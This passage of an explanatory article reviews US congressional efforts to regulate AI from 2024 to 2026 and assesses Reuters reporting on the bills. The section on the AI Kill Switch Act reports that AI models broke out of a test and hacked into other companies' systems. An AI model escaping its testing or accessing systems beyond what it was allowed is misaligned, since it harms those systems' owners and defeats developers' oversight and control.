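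None of the three bills became law before the November election. Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake ban in March 2025 with the same four colleagues (U.S. Congress' *S. 1213* (2025)). That July, she reintroduced the bill for election offices with Collins and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat (U.S. Congress' *S. 2346* (2025)). Both went to the Rules Committee, which McConnell has chaired since January 2025. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) shows no later action on the first, and PolicySoup's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025) lists the second as still in committee. No new version of the disclaimer bill has turned up.

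### The year-end package of 2024

Schumer's last chance was the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of a new Congress. On September 24, he predicted "a nice robust AI package at the end of the year," according to the consultancy FGS Global (2024). Steidler's *Lame Duck AI Legislation Gets Some Life* cites an October 18 Politico report that leaders of both parties were negotiating privately.

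Three days later, Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024) described a possible package to boost research and promote guidelines for using AI. The next morning, Bloomberg Law's *Year-end AI bill gains steam, but Congress has challenges ahead* (2024) reported that Schumer had opened talks with McConnell, Johnson and Jeffries. Neither story shows a byline outside the paywall.

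Even a successful deal would have imposed few new duties on AI companies. By Election Day, Axios (2024) expected Congress to focus on research bills, including CREATE AI and the Future of AI Innovation Act, and to leave bias, disinformation, copyright and job losses until the following year.

Then Republicans won the presidency and both chambers. A week after the vote, Axios (2024) noted that they had little reason to bargain with Democrats when they could wait two months and write their own bills, and that only 24 legislative days remained. In December, Schumer said he and Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, and he blamed Senate Republicans for walking away after the election. But on the Senate floor he spoke of ongoing "productive talks" with Johnson, which sounds less like a finished agreement.

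Schumer was assigning blame for his own failed project, but the timing supports part of his account. Republicans gained most of their leverage on election night. But Cruz had been fighting the Future of AI Innovation Act since the summer, and the Commerce Committee had rescheduled its session on the AI bills several times before approving a batch on July 31. The package was probably in trouble before the November election.

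Congress did pass some AI provisions that December, in the annual defense bill. The provisions directed defense agencies to start pilot programs and adopt more AI, and included little regulation. The law firm Mintz (2024) called them the first AI provisions to pass in that two-year Congress, but that Congress had already passed several in the previous year's defense law.

### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

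Congressional leaders also included the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the year-end spending bill they unveiled on December 17. It was the only bill regulating AI to be included, although the sponsors of others had fought for theirs, according to Axios (2024). Trump and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill within a day, and Congress instead passed a shorter one without the act. The act was reintroduced in January 2025. The Senate passed it without objection in February, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19.

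The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. The harm is easy to understand, and the victims are often teenagers. The act regulates the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, so Congress did not have to settle how to test AI models or who should license them.

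The TAKE IT DOWN Act's sponsors mattered at least as much. Cruz, the main Republican opponent of the 2024 bills, wrote it with Klobuchar, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. A similar bill shows how much this helped. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate by unanimous consent in July 2024 (Congressional Record (2024)), but the House never voted on it that year. Civil liberties groups raised a free-speech objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act much like Fischer's, warning that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete lawful posts, but no senator took up their case.

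### Counting bills, and Schumer's "months"

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. A low rate is normal, because Congress enacts only a few percent of all bills on any subject. The number introduced also includes repeats, since each House or Senate version of the CREATE AI Act counts separately, as does each reintroduction.

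The number of laws, by contrast, understates what Congress has done on AI. Nearly half of those enacted were AI provisions inside defense or spending laws, where a single law can contain many separate measures. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, arguably the most expansive AI law so far, was one division of a defense act. It set up a White House office, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. A count also gives that law the same weight as a minor instruction to one agency.

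The researchers found that none of the laws created broad powers to regulate AI or prohibited its use. They published this finding in June 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which restricts what people publish but does not regulate AI development.

Schumer had expected much more, and sooner. He made his best-known forecast at CSIS in June 2023: "Months would be the proper timeline that I would give you." The Washington Examiner's *Senate stalls on artificial intelligence legislation while Schumer organizes ‘forums’* included it the next month. In October, he said senators would "put out proposals" on the same timeline, according to The Washington Times (2023). If he meant only proposals, he was roughly right, since the roadmap arrived within a year. But most listeners took him to mean legislation, and The Hill reported in early 2024 that he had promised new rules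 within months and was now avoiding a timeline.

In May 2024, Schumer hoped to pass "a good number" of bipartisan bills by the end of the year. That Congress ended in January 2025, about 18 months after his CSIS speech, without passing the CREATE AI Act, the Future of AI Innovation Act or any of Klobuchar's three election bills. In September 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

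## Rozen's Reuters reports on AI bills in 2026

By June 2026, four months into her technology beat at Reuters, Rozen was covering AI bills in Congress. In her first confirmed story on one, she and David Shepardson reported that two House members had released a draft law that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Insurance Journal reprinted the story and credits both reporters.

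By then, several states had written their own AI rules, and lawmakers were arguing about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

### A draft to override the states

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House task force, wrote the draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Two more members from each party backed it, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Members publish a discussion draft to collect comments before they introduce a bill, so this one had no bill number and no committee could vote on it.

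The override would have applied to any state or local law specifically targeting the development of AI models and would have expired after three years, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws would still have applied to AI companies. But a state could not, for example, have required companies to test models before releasing them, Rozen and Shepardson wrote.

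Allison Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would preempt state laws including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its law on watermarks. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Mollenkamp pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

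In exchange, developers of the most advanced models would have taken on new duties:

- Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage.
- The same companies would have to hire federally licensed auditors to check whether they followed their plans and whether the plans were good enough.
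- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the government's AI testing center, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. It also included the shared computing service from the CREATE AI Act and $100 million a year for CAISI.

The version of Rozen and Shepardson's story reprinted in Insurance Journal omits the three-year limit and these duties. This makes the draft look more one-sided than it was, since the sponsors were offering federal rules in exchange for the state ones. The story does include the exception for state laws on the use of AI, which many readers of the 269-page draft would have missed.

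They wrote that tech firms praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents major tech firms, said Congress "must set a national standard." Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI. According to Insurance Journal, the group also listed harms the draft did not address, including housing discrimination, deepfakes and AI companions. States could have kept regulating many of those harms because they come from the use of AI. On these points, Public Citizen mostly objected that the federal rules were too narrow.

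Even some groups worried about catastrophic risk opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call he liked the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control over AI, but he rejected the override because "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

### The fight over preemption

The sponsors were returning to an idea that the Senate had recently rejected. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz championed a version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to strip the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment.

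The Senate was less united than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed, but he had not given up on preemption. The moratorium would have suspended state laws without offering federal safety rules in their place. Obernolte and Trahan's draft was shorter and narrower, and it included some federal safety rules.

In December 2025, Trump tried to act without Congress by signing an order against state AI rules that his administration considered too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and Trump threatened to withhold federal broadband funding from states that had them. Such an order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws. Ted Lieu's office said the next day that "only Congress can establish" a national framework that preempts state laws, according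 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass such a framework.

Supporters of a single standard argue that AI is a national product. In a joint op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state while people use them in all 50, and that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines." The law firm DLA Piper quotes the op-ed in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said a patchwork of 50 state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China and do little for consumers.

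Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in a statement quoted by Roll Call. He argued that state lawmakers had stepped in on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked senators to set a strong federal minimum and let states add to it.

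The two sides often describe the choice as one between a federal ceiling, which would stop states from going further than Congress does, and a floor, which would let them. The case for a ceiling is stronger for rules on developing AI than for rules on using it, because a company can't easily train a separate model for every state. The strictest large state could therefore set the rule for the whole country. Houchin's side sees that as the problem, but it is also why a California law can protect people in states that have passed nothing. The bills that died in 2024 support Carson's side, because a ceiling is a bad choice if Congress then takes years to update it.

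On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer. The bill would still have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

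The House did not vote on it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Less than six months earlier, she had supported barring states from exceeding the federal rules. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

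The June story correctly described the draft's text and identified who would fight over it. Trahan has since dropped the ban in the story's headline, but her bill still includes the outside auditors, which the story didn't mention. A discussion draft shows what its sponsors agree on when they publish it, but they publish it to get objections and may change their positions after hearing them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

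In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI models had hacked into other companies' systems. In OpenAI's case, this happened after they broke out of a test of an unreleased model. Lieu, the California Democrat who had co-led the House task force, responded within days with a bill co-written by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

Rozen covered the House bill on July 23 in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, which lists only her byline on the website of KELO, a South Dakota radio station. She reported that the bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Officials could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario," when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

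The story is brief and relies on the bill's text and a post by Lieu on X. It does not quote a critic, a company or an independent expert, and it credits Politico with reporting the bill first. KELO published it about half an hour after Lieu's office posted its announcement. A reporter working that quickly can read the main definitions and describe the new power, but has little time to find out who would vote for the bill or how the shutdown would work.

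According to Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the department could also order a slowdown, and would first consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems.

Broadband Breakfast's later account shows that the bill would cover few companies. The AI system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if a company ignored an emergency order.

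The bill also has an important gap, because it may not cover an unreleased model that escapes during a test, the kind of failure that prompted the bill. It covers systems that companies offer to outsiders, and it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. As written, the bill is narrower than Lieu's description of a law for a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails."

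Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass the bill before the session ended. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, which may help him get the bill a vote in the next Congress. In late November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

### Blaming Trump's ties to the industry

Two weeks after the Kill Switch Act story, Rozen and Alper (2026) reported in *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats* that critics on the left and right both blamed Trump's ties to the tech industry for Washington's failure to do more on AI. The reprint by the Wisconsin radio station WSAU names Rozen and Alexandra Alper in the byline.

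Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Reuters there was "too cozy a relationship" between AI companies and government staff. He described himself as an opponent of the administrative state but said AI needed at least a basic regulator. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said Trump had been "AWOL" because he believed the companies' billionaire owners supported him. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made a similar accusation on X.

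Rozen and Alper found in campaign records that tech companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Elon Musk probably accounts for most of that total, since he spent more than $250 million to help Trump win. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and its founders have given $12 million since Trump returned to office.

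These records are stronger evidence than the quotations, but they show only that donors had reason to expect their views to be heard, not that the money changed a decision. Trump's advisers also gave a reason for light regulation. David Sacks, his former AI czar, argued that rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Sacks, the White House and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the story includes no new defense of Trump's policy.

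"Inaction" in the headline is also a little strong, because Trump had signed an order in June asking developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. But the tests were voluntary, and two months later the administration had not published details of how they would work.

The agreement between left and right had limited value in Congress. Bannon and Amy Kremer, the other Trump supporter quoted, do not hold office, and the story quotes no Republican lawmaker. A bill needs Republican votes, and Bannon's criticism might at most give a Republican member some political cover to vote for it.

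### Plans for a Democratic Congress

Rozen wrote about Congress again three days after the November election. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story with her sole byline, describes planned bills on electricity costs from data centers, independent testing of advanced AI, and companies' liability for harm.

Rozen attributes the overall plan to "lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates," some of them unnamed. Aides often know what their bosses intend before a bill is written, but readers can't judge an unnamed aide's motives or hold that person to a prediction. Francis Grubar, Trahan's deputy chief of staff, said on the record that Trahan would push to have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards and would also pursue a bill on liability. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on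 independent evaluators but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Reports about plans are least reliable on timing. On May 21, Rozen and two colleagues reported that Trump could sign an order on AI and cybersecurity as soon as that day, but he signed one at the start of June.

Rozen wrote that any AI legislation would face "steep odds" while Trump was president, because he had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. The election results support that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. With every member voting, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. They would need four Republican senators even to end debate on an ordinary Senate bill.

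Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Rozen that the chances of legislation were "much higher than people anticipate." He said a crisis could change Republicans' minds, or Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Several earlier AI provisions became law in such bills.

Democrats also have not decided who will write the bills. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, had declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader on December 1, has not taken a position. His working group faced the same problem in 2024.

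Trump may object less to requirements for AI developers than to laws that impose them. In early December, the White House's SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan had proposed outside audits in June.

### The bills in December 2026

By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

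Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would have independent organizations evaluate advanced models but would not set binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

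Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be introduced again.
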